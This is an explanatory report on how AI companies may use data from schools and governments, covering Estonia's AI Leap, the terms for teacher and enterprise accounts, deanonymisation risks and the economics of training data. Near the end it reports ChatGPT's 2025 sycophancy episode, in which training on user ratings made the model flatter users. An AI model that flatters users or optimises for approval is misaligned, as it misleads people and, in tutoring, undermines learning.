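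Estonia's education ministry pays half of AI Leap's €4 million budget for the pilot year and private partners pay the rest, so the programme is not entirely free. Estonia also required OpenAI and Google to agree not to train their language models on student data and to store the programme's data in agreed data centres, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*.

The University of Tartu leads a randomised trial of the app, with Stanford University and OpenAI as partners. The trial combines pupils' chat logs with standardised tests and tracks changes in their motivation and persistence. The three partners have also developed a set of measuring tools called the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. One tool finds "learning moments" in de-identified conversations, another grades them, and a third follows the same learner over time. The suite can also take in exam scores, classroom observations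 and attendance records if a school system supplies them.

OpenAI says it wants the system to provide "a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". It could do this without breaking the ban on training. If the trial shows that pupils who explain their reasoning to the app do better on a test two months later, OpenAI could score a new model by how often it gets a simulated pupil to explain their reasoning, and train it to score higher. Estonian pupils would have supplied the evidence that this was worth training for, even though none of their words would have been used in the training.

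Consumer accounts cannot easily provide such evidence, because the vendor does not see their owners' exam results. OpenAI already had plenty of ordinary usage data from Estonia, where it counted one active ChatGPT account for every four citizens when it announced the schools deal. The programme added a link to exam results, so of these cases, Estonia best supports the premise that public deployments give vendors data they could not otherwise get.

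A vendor can also pay for smaller studies of this kind. In OpenAI's own randomised study of more than 300 college students, access to study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15% but made no clear difference in neuroscience. Estonia offers a larger group over a longer period, though so far smaller than the headline figure. By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week.

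OpenAI plans to release the suite to schools and universities as a public resource, so it would not keep all the benefit. But its description does not make clear whether the company would receive pupils' exam scores or only the results of the analysis. An education ministry should settle that in writing before it joins such a study, because only the first arrangement would give the company a file on each pupil.

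The programme commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished its work in June 2026. AI Leap lists 12 risks from the assessment, including that someone might use pupils' data against their interests and that schools may have too little control to meet their legal duties. The assessors describe these as possible scenarios and do not report any actual harm. AI Leap calls the analysis independent, though the centre belongs to the university that leads the trial. The team also included outside experts, such as a research director at the technology company Cybernetica. AI Leap is expanding across general and vocational education this school year, according to Eurydice, the EU's education information network, so more pupils may soon be affected.

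### Why de-identified text can still identify a pupil

OpenAI describes all the data in its measurement suite as de-identified. But following one pupil over several months requires linking her conversations with a code, and the more she writes under that code, the easier it becomes to identify her.

In an example from Sparks, a teacher uploads her reading exercises for pupils with a type of dyslexia. One pupil's essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher asks for help with a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a trip to Maine. Even if none of these texts contains a name, together they can point to one child, her disability and her family's troubles.

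Combining such details can quickly narrow down which pupil is being described. Suppose a school has 600 pupils, 60 of whom have dyslexia, and the parents of 2% of pupils separated during the year. If the two facts are unrelated, about one pupil fits both (60 × 0.02 = 1.2). The holiday in Maine would then probably be enough to identify the pupil.

Language models can now do this kind of matching on a large scale. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested a program that looks for people who appear in two collections of anonymised writing. In one test, it matched accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. In another, it matched the earlier and later parts of Reddit users' histories, which the researchers had separated. A language model extracted revealing details from each person's text, a search found similar people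 in the other collection, and a model then compared the most likely candidates. At its best, the program found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches at that level of accuracy.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) tested whether people could be identified from their conversations with an AI system. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews that its model conducted with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Li used ordinary commercial models with web search to examine 24 of the scientists' interviews, and linked six to specific published works and therefore to those works' authors. In some cases this singled out the person interviewed. Anthropic had prepared the interviews for publication, so the result suggests that even a careful company can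 miss clues that a model with web search will find.

Neither experiment used pupils' work, and Sparks notes that no research of this kind has used student data. Most pupils have published less than a scientist or a regular forum user, so a stranger would have less to match their chats against. A vendor or school could identify pupils more easily because it may hold names and class lists in another database. The risk of identification is highest when an organisation that can look up the names keeps long histories of text, and very low for a count of 800,000 messages about lesson planning.

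### Whether counting conversations does any harm

Defenders of aggregate analysis, which reports only totals and percentages for large groups, argue that it exposes nobody and gives schools information they need. Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* discusses Anthropic's student study alongside the university's own student surveys. The essay calls it reassuring that "nobody is peeking at anyone's homework" and suggests this matters for getting honest signals.

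Anthropic's staff study supports this view. The company also surveyed 22 academics at Northeastern University, who rated grading as the task AI did least well. Yet in 48.9% of the study's conversations about grading, staff had largely handed the task over to Claude. A survey alone could easily have missed this, and a university with a policy on AI grading would want to know it.

The argument is convincing for totals that a company publishes, but the company chooses which totals to publish. OpenAI grouped its 1.9 million messages under tasks that help educators save time, although a count of messages does not measure time saved. A school cannot check how the classifier sorted its teachers' messages, and it sees only the answers to questions the vendor chose to ask. If the vendor keeps the conversations, it can analyze them again later to answer different questions.

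Schools can also get some of the most useful evidence about learning without a vendor's logs. OpenAI cites a randomised study of nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey, in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice work but lowered their scores by 17% when they later worked without it. Hints designed by teachers largely prevented the loss. Researchers found this by testing the students, which is a better measure of learning than any count of what they typed.

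Pupils' own views deserve more weight than they usually get. The media scholar Andra Siibak, who also worked on the AI Leap risk assessment, writes in *Tehisintellekt hariduses* (2026) that public debate about data in education mostly concerns the opinions of adults. According to Apolitical, pupils who tried the Estonian app before its release valued the promise that their conversations would not train the model. They might well accept a count of how many people ask about fractions and still object to a record of their own persistence from month to month. A school could reasonably draw the same line, since long individual histories carry most of the privacy risk and are probably worth more to the vendor.

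## What the contracts say about training on users' data

OpenAI may train its models on conversations in ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but it has promised not to train on conversations in ChatGPT for Teachers. The terms differ even though both can give much the same comments on the same essay. Anthropic makes the same distinction between its consumer accounts and Claude for Teachers.

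The type of account is a much better guide than the price to what a company may do with the data. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* cover both the free version of Claude and Claude Pro, a paid plan for individuals. Anthropic may therefore train on the chats of a student who pays for Claude Pro, but not on those of a teacher whose free account is under different terms.

### The terms for each kind of user

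Students with consumer accounts accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's consumer terms. Teachers accept OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* or Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*. Both teacher contracts come with a data processing agreement, which for OpenAI is the OpenAI Student Data Privacy Agreement (2025). School districts normally accept the same documents on behalf of all their teachers.

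Government agencies start from the terms for business customers. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the OpenAI Services Agreement to 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to 17 June 2025. Agencies buy through GSA contracts, which can change the standard wording.

The table compares the terms. Some details about retention and human review come from the companies' help pages, and the retention periods for consumer Claude accounts come from MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025).

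| User and product | Date of main terms | Training on content | Retention | Human review | Feedback | Changes to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ChatGPT | 1 January 2026 | Yes, unless the student opts out | No period in the terms | Not covered in the terms | Free use | 30 days' notice if materially adverse |
| Student, Claude | 8 October 2025 | Yes, unless the student opts out | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Review of flagged chats | Training allowed even after an opt-out | About a month's notice of the 2025 change |
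| Teacher or district, ChatGPT for Teachers | 1 January 2026 | No | Student data deleted when the agreement ends | Authorised staff, and contractors checking for abuse | Free use | 30 days' notice if materially adverse; the privacy agreement needs both signatures |
| Teacher or district, Claude for Teachers | Undated | No | Deleted on request, and within 30 days when a district leaves | Staff, agents and advisers who need to know | Free use | 30 days after posting, not retroactive |
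| Agency, ChatGPT Enterprise | 1 January 2026 | No, unless the agency explicitly agrees | Until users delete their chats, or a limit of 90 days or more that the agency sets | Limits vary by service | Free use | Depends on the GSA contract |
| Agency, Claude | 17 June 2025 | No, unless the agency switches on data sharing | Deleted on request | Staff, agents and advisers who need to know | Free use | 30 days after posting, unless the GSA contract differs |

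A teacher who signs up on her own gets nearly the same data protection as a district, but OpenAI requires her to confirm that her school has authorised her to accept the terms on its behalf. Anthropic has a similar rule. Whether she may lawfully upload pupils' work is a separate question. A teacher who can't honestly confirm that she has the school's authorisation may find it easier to open a consumer account, where nobody will ask about her employer but the company may train on what she types.

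Districts can get terms that individual teachers can't. Since August 2026, districts in 16 states have been able to adopt a standard privacy agreement that OpenAI has already signed, without having to negotiate one. Very large buyers can also change the main contract, as California State University did in January 2025 when it bought ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. OpenAI's contract with the university replaces all click-through terms, so a student who clicks "I agree" on a pop-up doesn't weaken it.

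Jisc, a British non-profit that advises colleges on technology, compared the terms of free consumer accounts in January 2025. Google could train on what people typed into Gemini, though it had recently let them opt out. Microsoft did not train on consumer Copilot chats, and at that time neither did Anthropic. Anthropic has since changed its policy, so the information on Google and Microsoft may also be out of date. For schools, Google says its education-focused models don't train on user data, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare*.

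### A training clause, word by word

In its 2025 terms for organisations, OpenAI promised not to use "Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer "explicitly agrees to such use". ConductAtlas recorded the same clause in 2026.

The promise binds only OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, ChatGPT may send parts of a conversation to an outside app that the user has enabled, and the app maker's terms then apply. Claude for Teachers connects to education products such as MagicSchool and TeachFX, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for third-party features. A district with a firm promise from Anthropic could therefore still lose control of an essay that a teacher sends to a connected app.

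"Customer Content" does not include everything a vendor can learn from its users. OpenAI may run any business data through automated classifiers, partly "to better understand how our services are used", and it treats the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the customer's data. For ChatGPT for Teachers, it says it may classify content "for safety and quality". This could explain how OpenAI counted teachers' messages about report cards without breaking its promise on training. But the classification is still hard to reconcile with a ban on using content to improve the service, because OpenAI has to process the content to produce the labels, and companies usually study how people use a product to improve it.

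The contracts may also leave a gap for de-identified data. The Teacher Access Terms forbid OpenAI from using a teacher's content to develop or improve its services, with no exception for de-identified content. But the Student Data Privacy Agreement lets OpenAI use de-identified data for any purpose that privacy law allows, and keep it after the contract ends. The privacy agreement prevails if the two documents conflict, so OpenAI could argue that it may train on de-identified essays. A school could reply that there is no conflict, because permission under a privacy agreement does not cancel a separate promise not to use the content. The school's reading seems better, but the wording leaves room for a dispute.

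Under OpenAI's strict definition, de-identified data must contain nothing that someone could link to a particular person, alone or in combination with other information. The essay about the holiday in Maine would probably fail that test even without the pupil's name. But OpenAI would apply the test itself, and the school would not see the result.

"Develop or improve" is broader than "train". If OpenAI's engineers use a stored conversation to check whether a new model gives better comments on essays, they are improving the service without training a model on it. The ban in the business and teacher terms covers that use.

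OpenAI may use content from students on consumer accounts to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, but the opt-out applies only to training. Read literally, these terms let OpenAI test a new model on a student's essay even after she has opted out.

Anthropic's promise to schools and businesses that it "may not train models on Customer Content" uses the narrower verb, "train", and on its own would allow the same kind of testing. But Anthropic also treats customer content as confidential information, which it may use only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract. Together, the two clauses protect a school about as well as OpenAI's wording does.

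### What "by default" permits

OpenAI says that it does not train on institutional data "by default" on its *ChatGPT for Teachers* help page, on its enterprise privacy page and in its August 2026 announcement to school districts. The Teacher Access Terms omit that phrase and ban such training without exceptions. Those terms are the entire agreement between OpenAI and the teacher, so the contract is stricter than the advertising, and there is little reason to worry about the phrase "by default" in the case of ChatGPT for Teachers.

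Business and government customers can still agree to training on their data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says customers who build on its models can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying the models. By that description, one programmer's feedback on an answer might count as the organisation's agreement, at least for the data attached to the feedback.

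Anthropic's ban on training also has an exception, but it is in a separate document, the *Service Specific Terms*, so a buyer who read only the main contract would miss it. A customer can switch on Development Partner Mode, which lets Anthropic train on the data the customer submits. Both the commercial terms and the K-12 terms incorporate the *Service Specific Terms*, though the free teacher plan may not offer the setting.

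An institution might have a good reason to opt in to training. Kristen DiCerbo, chief learning officer of the education non-profit Khan Academy, told Axios that training on a diverse set of student data would make models less biased. Several educators said that institutions could technically allow it but were unlikely to. For a public body, the important point is who decides. California State University addressed this with a contract that bans training unconditionally and allows different terms only with written consent from an authorised officer or employee, but keeps the "unless Customer explicitly agrees" exception for other kinds of improvement.

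Consumer accounts have the opposite default, and few people change defaults. According to a report carried by techyes, when Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats in 2025, users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training.

OpenAI says that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about older ones. A student who starts using ChatGPT in September and opts out in December may already have contributed a term's worth of essays to the training data. She could have avoided this by using Temporary Chat, since OpenAI does not train on those conversations.

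### Exceptions for safety and feedback

The clause recorded by ConductAtlas lets Anthropic train on conversations from consumer Claude accounts, even if the user has opted out, when the user gives feedback on a conversation or the company flags it for safety review. The safety exception could matter in schools because pupils write about subjects such as self-harm, violence and abuse, and the flagged conversations may be among those they would least like anyone to keep.

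OpenAI's teacher terms don't make clear whether the company may train safety filters on users' content. It may use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services. Training a filter on a flagged essay seems to fall under both the permission and the ban. Anthropic's K-12 terms have no safety exception in the training clause itself, so on a plain reading they forbid training a filter as well as training Claude.

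Every contract in the table has a gap on feedback. OpenAI may use a teacher's feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use it without obligation to the teacher. Neither clause makes clear whether feedback includes the conversation being rated or only the rating or comment. Until the companies clarify this in writing, teachers can avoid the risk by not rating answers that involve pupils' work.

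Some features of an institutional account have their own rules. A teacher can build a custom version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, and upload class materials to it. If she shares it, OpenAI gets an irrevocable licence to use, store, copy, modify and distribute what she uploaded. The licence seems to exist so that OpenAI can run and promote shared GPTs, but it has no exception for files about pupils.

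OpenAI Academy, the company's free training site, is covered by OpenAI's consumer terms rather than its business or enterprise terms, even when someone signs in with a work account. OpenAI uses the Academy to train teachers, so a teacher who posted a pupil's essay there during a course could lose the protection she had in her classroom account.

If these service terms conflict with a customer's main agreement, the service terms prevail. But the Student Data Privacy Agreement prevails over any other agreement. A dispute about a shared GPT that contained pupils' data would therefore begin with the question of which document takes precedence.

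### Whether the promise lasts

A promise not to train protects customers much less if it ends with the contract while the vendor still holds the data. OpenAI's May 2025 terms for organisations did not include the ban on using customer content in the list of provisions that would outlast the agreement. However, the company had to delete that content within 30 days, except for material it was legally required to keep or had identified as abusive. A surviving clause also gave it only the rights it needed to deliver the service. A former customer would therefore have had a decent argument against later training, but a more complicated one than if the ban had survived.

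Under its current data processing agreement, OpenAI will return or delete personal data "at Customer's instruction" once the contract ends, so a district should send that instruction and keep a copy.

Anthropic's list of provisions that survive termination also omits the training clause, but it includes confidentiality and any provision that must survive to fulfil its essential purpose. Since customer content counts as confidential, training on a former customer's chats would almost certainly break the terms. California State University got the clearest protection. Its contract bars OpenAI from using the university's data for financial gain outside the contract, even if the gain comes after the contract ends.

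Vendors can also change a promise while the customer is still using the product. Under its older consumer terms, Anthropic would not train on users' private material, with exceptions for feedback and safety review. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on chats unless users switched the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). A college that had relied on Jisc's list in January 2025 would have been giving its students wrong advice by October.

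OpenAI has also slightly loosened its promise not to train on organisations' data. Its *Business terms* (2023) had no exception for customers who agree to training, but the California contract signed in January 2025 did. This matters much less than Anthropic's change, because an organisation that does nothing keeps the old protection.

Schools have some protection against a similar reversal. Anthropic can update its K-12 terms with 30 days' notice, but changes are not retroactive, so lesson plans from before a change should stay under the old promise. OpenAI can change its Teacher Access Terms with similar notice, but amending the Student Data Privacy Agreement requires both parties' signatures. A teacher who disliked a change to the main terms would have to stop using the product within 30 days, possibly in the middle of a school year.

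Enforcing any of these promises could be difficult. Both companies cap their liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid over the past 12 months, whichever is greater, so the cap for a free product is $100, as far as the law allows it. A school could still ask for an order to stop the misuse, but it would first have to discover the misuse. Anthropic lets districts audit its controls once a year. OpenAI allows an annual audit where data protection law requires one, at the customer's expense, and may sometimes provide a summary of its own audit reports instead. Few school districts have staff who could tell from such an audit whether students' essays had entered a training set.

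### Free premium plans for students

Some companies have also offered their paid plans directly to students. In 2025, Google began giving students over 18 a free year of AI Pro, according to Axios. AI Pro is a plan for individuals, so students probably use it through personal Google accounts under consumer terms. If the policy that Jisc described for free Gemini accounts also covers AI Pro, Google may train on students' conversations unless they opt out.

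That would make data collection a much more plausible motive for the student offer than for the teacher products. A student with a premium plan can upload long readings, drafts and lecture notes for a year, and Google does not have to persuade a university to permit training. But it would not prove that Google wanted the data, since a free year is also a good way to win subscribers.

Students are the group most likely to be on consumer terms. The free teacher products exclude them, and Anthropic directs students over 18 to its consumer terms. OpenAI accepts consumer users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission for those under 18. If a school has not bought accounts for its pupils, a consumer account may therefore be their only way to use ChatGPT.

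Universities can avoid this by paying for institutional accounts. The University of Notre Dame lists ChatGPT Edu at $240 per user per year. It has approved ChatGPT Edu and its institutional version of Gemini for student records protected by federal privacy law, and it tells staff and students to put only publicly available information into free tools without such protection. A student with a free account and an institutional one can use either for the same homework, so the protection depends partly on her remembering which one she has open.

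### Use outside approved accounts

The best available figure on unapproved use is still from Thomson Reuters, which found a rate of 27% among government professionals. At that rate, an agency of 50,000 people would have 13,500 such users. The survey didn't measure how many prompts they sent, so we can't tell from it how much sensitive text left the approved systems. Some of those users may also have opted out of training.

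Evidence from education is less direct. Axios reports that teachers often use free chatbots without district approval or formal guidance, but gives no percentage. During Anthropic's study of university staff, people with higher-education email addresses held about 450,000 conversations a day on consumer accounts. That total excludes anyone who signed up with a personal address. Many of these users may not have broken any rule, because their university had no approved assistant or allowed them to use their own, but no institutional contract covered their consumer accounts.

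Companies probably get most of the data that critics worry about from consumer accounts, where they may train on essays, drafts and files unless the user opts out. From institutional accounts, they get labels, telemetry and feedback, but they may train on content only if the customer agrees or a gap in the contract's wording allows it.

This is a problem for the claim that the free teacher products are a way to collect training data. Many teachers already used ChatGPT, presumably through consumer accounts. When such a teacher moves her work to ChatGPT for Teachers, OpenAI loses the right to train on it. If the company mainly wanted lesson plans and pupils' essays for training, it would have done better to leave her on the consumer account. The argument is weaker for teachers who had never used a chatbot, or had kept pupils' work out of one, because their accounts give the company new material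 to classify.

Schools can affect which accounts teachers and pupils use. Tammy Wincup, chief executive of the school software company Securly, told Axios that most schools had blocked chatbots through their web filters in 2024–25, and she expected many more to allow them the following year. A school that unblocks every chatbot without supplying an approved one leaves teachers and pupils to accept consumer terms on their own. Blocking them all has a similar weakness, because a filter on the school network doesn't cover a pupil's phone or a teacher's laptop at home.

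## How much school and government data is worth to an AI company

A company that promises not to train on teachers' chats gives up little if it already has plenty of similar text. The loss depends on the data's marginal value, which is how much one more conversation adds to what the company can already use.

Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether teachers prefer short or long comments on essays, and teachers are evenly split. With 10,000 ratings, it can estimate the split to within about 1 percentage point (at 95% confidence), and with a million, to within 0.098 points. Because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, another 100,000 would narrow it to 0.093 points, which would make no difference to the product. But if the company knew nothing about the preferences of some other group, such as dyslexic pupils writing in Estonian, 400 ratings from that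 group would let it estimate them to within about 5 points instead of guessing.

OpenAI gets hundreds of millions of messages about schoolwork every week from consumer accounts, so ordinary requests from teachers are worth very little to it. A smaller company with few teachers among its users would learn more from the same requests.

### When more use gives a company a lasting lead

Technology companies often hope that use will improve their product and that the better product will attract more use. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call this data-enabled learning and model it as a contest between two firms. In their model, the value of a firm's product to a customer is

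s + f(min(N, N̄))

Here s is the product's value before the firm has learned anything from customers, N is the amount of past customer business it has learned from, and f is the value this learning adds. N̄ is the threshold beyond which more data stops helping.

For example, suppose an established assistant is worth $20 a month on its own, and customer data has added another $5, the most it can add. A rival's assistant is worth $22 on its own, and customer data could add up to $4. Once the rival has gained the full $4, its assistant is worth $26 against $25, and it wins the customers if the two cost the same to run. Until then, the rival may have to sell at a loss, which makes sense if its later profits will be large enough.

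In this model, a firm subsidises current customers because their data will make the product more valuable to future ones, but it loses that reason once it passes its threshold. The theory therefore makes a data motive less likely for OpenAI than for companies with less use to learn from. Those may include xAI and Perplexity, which both charged federal agencies less than half of OpenAI's $1 price. But both started later and may have needed a lower price to get noticed. A data motive would also make sense only if their contracts let them learn from what agencies type.

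*Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, uses everyday products to illustrate several reasons a lead in data can fade. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, so Nest's early start did not keep rivals out. An AI assistant may learn what a lesson plan should look like almost as quickly. Rivals can also copy any improvement they can see. If OpenAI learns from its users that teachers want a report card template, Google can add one soon after OpenAI does.

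Data can also go out of date. Teachers' complaints about a model's mistakes are of little use once its replacement no longer makes those mistakes. Records of how children misunderstand fractions should stay useful for much longer, because new pupils tend to make the same mistakes each year.

The lead lasts longer when rare cases matter. Hagiu and Wright point out that driver-assistance systems need far more data to go from 99% to 99.99% accuracy than to reach 90%, but the improvement is worth a great deal because lives depend on it. An AI assistant for schools also faces rare cases, such as a pupil who hints at abuse in an essay about the holidays. A company might need millions of ordinary essays to find enough of these.

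Some of what an AI product learns from a customer's data helps only that customer. An assistant that remembers a teacher's marking style becomes more useful to her and harder for her to leave, but no more attractive to a teacher who has never tried it. The vendor therefore has a reason to keep her using it even if her chats are worthless for training.

### Data that several companies can use at once

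A school can give the same set of anonymised essays to five companies, and each can train on all of them. Economists call such a good nonrival, meaning that one company's use of it doesn't prevent another's. The model in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) implies that society may gain when many firms use the same data, even after accounting for privacy, but that firms may hoard their data for fear that competitors will use it to overtake them.

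How much a company will pay for data depends partly on whether its rivals can get the same data. Jones and Tonetti argue that people already get Gmail and Tesla cars partly in exchange for giving the companies exclusive rights to data, and that this exclusivity holds back competition. A free assistant could have the same effect in schools. If a ministry used only one vendor's assistant and let the vendor train on pupils' work, that vendor would have a collection its rivals lacked. The ministry would keep its own copies, but it would have given one company access that it could have sold to several or offered to all.

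A single school has little power to negotiate when an AI company wants its data. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, observe that one person who withholds data from an AI developer has effectively no bargaining power, because a few examples are unlikely to change the model. They propose a national trust that would license training data to companies in exchange for a share of the companies' revenue. The same reasoning suggests that an education ministry could negotiate better terms than a district, especially if it controls most of the school records in a language.

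### What schools and governments have that the web lacks

The web has many correct solutions to subtraction problems but far fewer records of how a particular child learns to subtract. Such a record might show that a child always took the smaller digit from the larger in September, still did it in November after two explanations, and stopped in January after drawing a number line. With enough of these records, a company might be able to train a model to choose the explanation most likely to work.

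Some evidence suggests that current text does not teach models to predict a tutor's next move. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, asked Llama 3 and GPT-4o to predict what maths tutors would do next. The models struggled, although the tutors' choices strongly predicted how the students would do. Both models are now old, so newer ones may predict better.

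Teachers' corrections are useful for a similar reason. When a teacher rewrites the assistant's comment on an essay, the two versions show what was wrong and how an expert would fix it. The equivalent in government might be a caseworker's draft decision with a supervisor's changes, where the public normally sees at most the final letter.

The team that runs compar:IA, a French government website where the public can compare chatbots, reports that the site has collected little professional work from law, healthcare and internal administration, because people hesitate to submit confidential work that the government may publish (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

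Even ordinary text can be scarce in languages other than English. French made up only 0.16% of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2, according to Termignon and colleagues, although hundreds of millions of people speak it. School essays in Estonian or Danish would add proportionally more to a company's data than the same number in English. But many Estonians used ChatGPT before the schools programme began, so OpenAI already had some data from Estonian users.

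### What training on conversations has achieved

The largest tutoring experiment comes from Polygence, a company that pairs school students with PhD-level mentors for projects that usually last four to six months. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used data from more than 100,000 hours of this tutoring to fine-tune (train further) versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. After fine-tuning, students' share of the words in a conversation doubled, and conversations had 50% more turns. The models became more like Polygence's human tutors, whose students did nearly 30% of the talking, compared with 5–15% for students using most standard models.

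These are large changes in how a model talks, but they don't show that anyone learned more. The "students" in the main tests were a second model that the researchers had trained to imitate Polygence's students. Perczel and Chow also run Polygence, which would benefit if tutoring records turned out to be valuable. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, reports evidence from studies with people that such tutors can improve learning, but says that fluent dialogue and high marks for teaching style are not enough to show that a tutor does.

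Other researchers have trained models on everyday chats. Many use WildChat, a public collection whose creators offered people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). Critics suspect that free AI tools in schools involve the same exchange, but WildChat's creators stated the terms openly.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 of these conversations, using each user's next message as a hint about what was wrong with the previous answer. Suppose a teacher asks for an email to parents, gets one that begins "Hey", and replies that it should be formal. The program shows the model her reply and measures how likely the model would now be to write each word of its first draft. If the probability of "Hey"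 falls from 20% to 5%, the word gets a score of log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, and training makes the model less likely to use it in such emails. Words that become more likely get positive scores.

The gains were modest. One model, Qwen3-8B, went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The 14,000 conversations came from a filtered set of about 3% of WildChat, mainly conversations in which users complained, corrected the model or asked for changes. With 14,000 random conversations, the gain was 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and the model did slightly worse on hard maths and coding questions.

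When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a smaller model simply to reproduce the logged answers, its score on the same test fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, probably because older and weaker models had written many of those answers. A vendor's years of stored chats may therefore be less useful for training than their volume suggests.

Liu and colleagues also had mixed results. Training on the content of users' complaints helped the model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise was also unreliable, since some users praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused.

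*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) is more optimistic and argues that earlier tests underrated feedback because AI judges often fail to recognise a corrected answer. The researchers gave models real users' complaints and asked them to fix the answers. The share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The complaints therefore contained useful information, but the researchers did not train the models on them, and their human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of real conversations. Only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were specific to the user, such as someone who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan.

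The best commercial evidence comes from Cursor, a tool for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns users' reactions into training rewards and produces a new version of its model about every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests the next piece of code as the user types, improved more. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jai report that after training on whether users accepted its suggestions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

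These gains are worth having for a company with many customers, and Cursor could measure them on real work. But programming suits this method unusually well, because a programmer who deletes a bad edit does so inside Cursor, often within the hour. A teacher who gets a bad lesson plan may fix it in a word processor or not use it, and the vendor would not see either.

### Why a company might not want the data

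Training on user feedback can make a product worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. Pupils might well prefer an AI tutor that gives them the answer, so training it on their ratings could make it teach badly.

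Training on school or government records also carries legal risk. A company that promised not to train on them and did so anyway could face lawsuits and lose customers, and regulators may order it to destroy the models as well as the data. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data illegally collected from children through a weight-loss app. Losing a flagship model would cost an AI company far more than the records were worth.

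AI companies can also use substitutes for school data. Perczel and colleagues report that Google first paid people to act as pupils, but the results were too noisy for training. It then had more success with synthetic tutoring data made under the guidance of education experts. *ConvoLearn* (2026) describes a smaller attempt, in which researchers fine-tuned three open models on purpose-made tutoring dialogues. The study was a proof of concept with few raters, but the training needed only one graphics processor.

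Real conversations can also help produce artificial ones. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train a model that plays the user. A company with a good simulator can generate as many new conversations as it likes, which reduces the value of each additional real one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) could not find an open collection of real conversations about difficult reasoning, so it simulated users who pointed out errors in maths solutions.

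Simulated pupils are a weaker substitute for real data than simulated maths errors, because a child may be confused in ways that are missing from the simulator's training data. Jackson and colleagues chose to train on real use because they found people much harder to simulate than computers. But the supply of real tutoring records may grow too. The National Tutoring Observatory, a project of American universities, aims to collect a million interactions between teachers and students and open them to all developers.

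### What each user's data would have to be worth

In the earlier example, the cost of a free year was $96 per user. Nobody publishes a price for teachers' chats, but prices exist for other kinds of training data.

Before its 2024 stock market listing, the discussion site Reddit told investors that it expected to earn at least $66.4 million that year from licensing its data, or about 91 cents for each of its 73.1 million daily users. Late in 2024, the publisher HarperCollins agreed to license some of its non-fiction books for AI training. The three-year licences were priced at $5,000 per book, with half going to the author. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade training examples, said in 2025 that their pay averaged more than $85 an hour.

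| Comparison | Published price | What would repay a $96 free year |
|---|---|---|
| Public forum posts | About $0.91 per daily Reddit user per year | Data worth about 106 times as much as a Reddit user's |
| Books | $5,000 per HarperCollins title for three years | A year of data from 52 users worth as much as one book |
| Expert work | $85 an hour at Mercor | Data that saves 68 minutes of expert work per user |

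The price of Reddit's data is probably the closest guide to the value of everyday chats, since both are large amounts of informal writing of uneven quality. At that rate, a year of data from all 3.5 million federal employees (GSA's count) would be worth about $3.2 million. This estimate may be too low for confidential work, because Reddit's posts are public and several companies can license them.

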